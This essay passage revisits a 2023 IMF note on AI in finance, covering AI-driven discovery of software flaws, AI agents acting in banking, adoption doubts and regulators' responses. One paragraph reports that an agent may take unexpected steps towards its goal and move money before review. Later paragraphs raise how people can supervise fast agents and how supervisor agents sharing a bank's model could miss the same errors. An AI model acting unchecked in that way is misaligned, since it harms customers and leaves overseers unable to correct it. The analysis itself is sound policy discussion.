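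The 2023 note's cyber warning was right about the size of the problem but incomplete. The co-authors expected AI to help criminals deceive people, and they considered attacks on AI models, but they left out an important threat, AI that finds flaws in ordinary software. Georgieva focused on that threat in her IMF blog post of 15 October 2026. She wrote that AI speeds up both the discovery and the exploitation of such flaws, so that attack and defence move at machine speed. A serious attack on payments, trading or access to deposits could cause immediate losses and then a wider loss of confidence. Depositors might therefore run because they can't reach their money, even without a fabricated story.

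IMF staff had made a similar argument that June. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) warned that AI lets attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster, more often and more widely, and that shared infrastructure and common suppliers add to the danger. Rangachary Ravikumar, one of the co-authors, also worked on the 2021 paper. Georgieva called for resilience testing of banks and plans to keep critical services running, which is more concrete than anything on cyber risk in the 2023 note.

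### From text to action

In their discussion of explainability, Shabsigh and Boukherouaa reasoned that generative AI produces "not … decisions but … texts". They therefore saw it as suited to advice and analysis, with people making the decisions and taking responsibility for them. This fairly described a chatbot in 2023, but not an AI agent, which can use a language model to choose a step, carry it out in other software, check the result and choose the next step.

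Even in 2023, the premise didn't fit the whole note. The third route to instability involved "AI-driven trades", and in the conclusion the co-authors distinguished systems that execute decisions from those that only advise. They had noticed that AI might act, but they didn't work out what this would mean for the rest of their argument.

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2024) also covered "emerging AI agents" in *Intelligent financial system*, their analysis for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Anton Korinek, a panellist at the IMF's November 2021 event, co-wrote the paper. By 2026 agents were familiar enough in banking for Artificial Analysis to list a test in which they search a large collection of documents and then carry out several steps to resolve a customer's request.

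Agents can also act for a bank's customers. Pape (2026), in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, reported that two industry leaders told a conference that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer. A bank that sees an unusual payment normally asks whether the customer made it. If her agent made it, the bank also has to work out whether she authorised the payment, the agent misread her instructions, or someone else had taken control of the agent.

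An agent working inside a bank can cause trouble without malfunctioning. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, argued that an agent may take an unexpected step towards its assigned goal and create a weakness that staff struggle to spot in time, and that the problems can compound as it continues to work. Even small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only about 82 percent of the time (0.99^20). When an agent acts on a false figure without an analyst reviewing it first, the money may move before anyone has a chance to catch the error.

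It is unclear how many banks have given agents this much freedom. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advised taking claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt", because the industry has no clear definition of adoption and no good way to measure the return. Two weeks later, Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, described big banks as pulling back, and suggested that digital identities and better management of agents might solve many of the problems. Agents can now do more than the 2023 note assumed, but there is little evidence that they run much of banking.

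Regulators are already acting, before better figures are available. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority called for tougher AI rules as agentic banking services spread, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Banks Are Embracing AI* that American and European banking regulators were examining agents, along with banks' cybersecurity and their ability to recover from serious disruption. The principle of supervision in proportion to risk suits this work well, since a system that can move money needs tighter control than one that drafts a memo. But Shabsigh and Boukherouaa left open how a person can supervise software that acts faster than anyone can read.

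PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reported that bank regulators who struggle to hire were building their own AI agents. This is one way to get the extra capacity the co-authors asked for in 2023, but a supervisor whose agents run on the same model as a bank's could easily miss the same errors as the bank.
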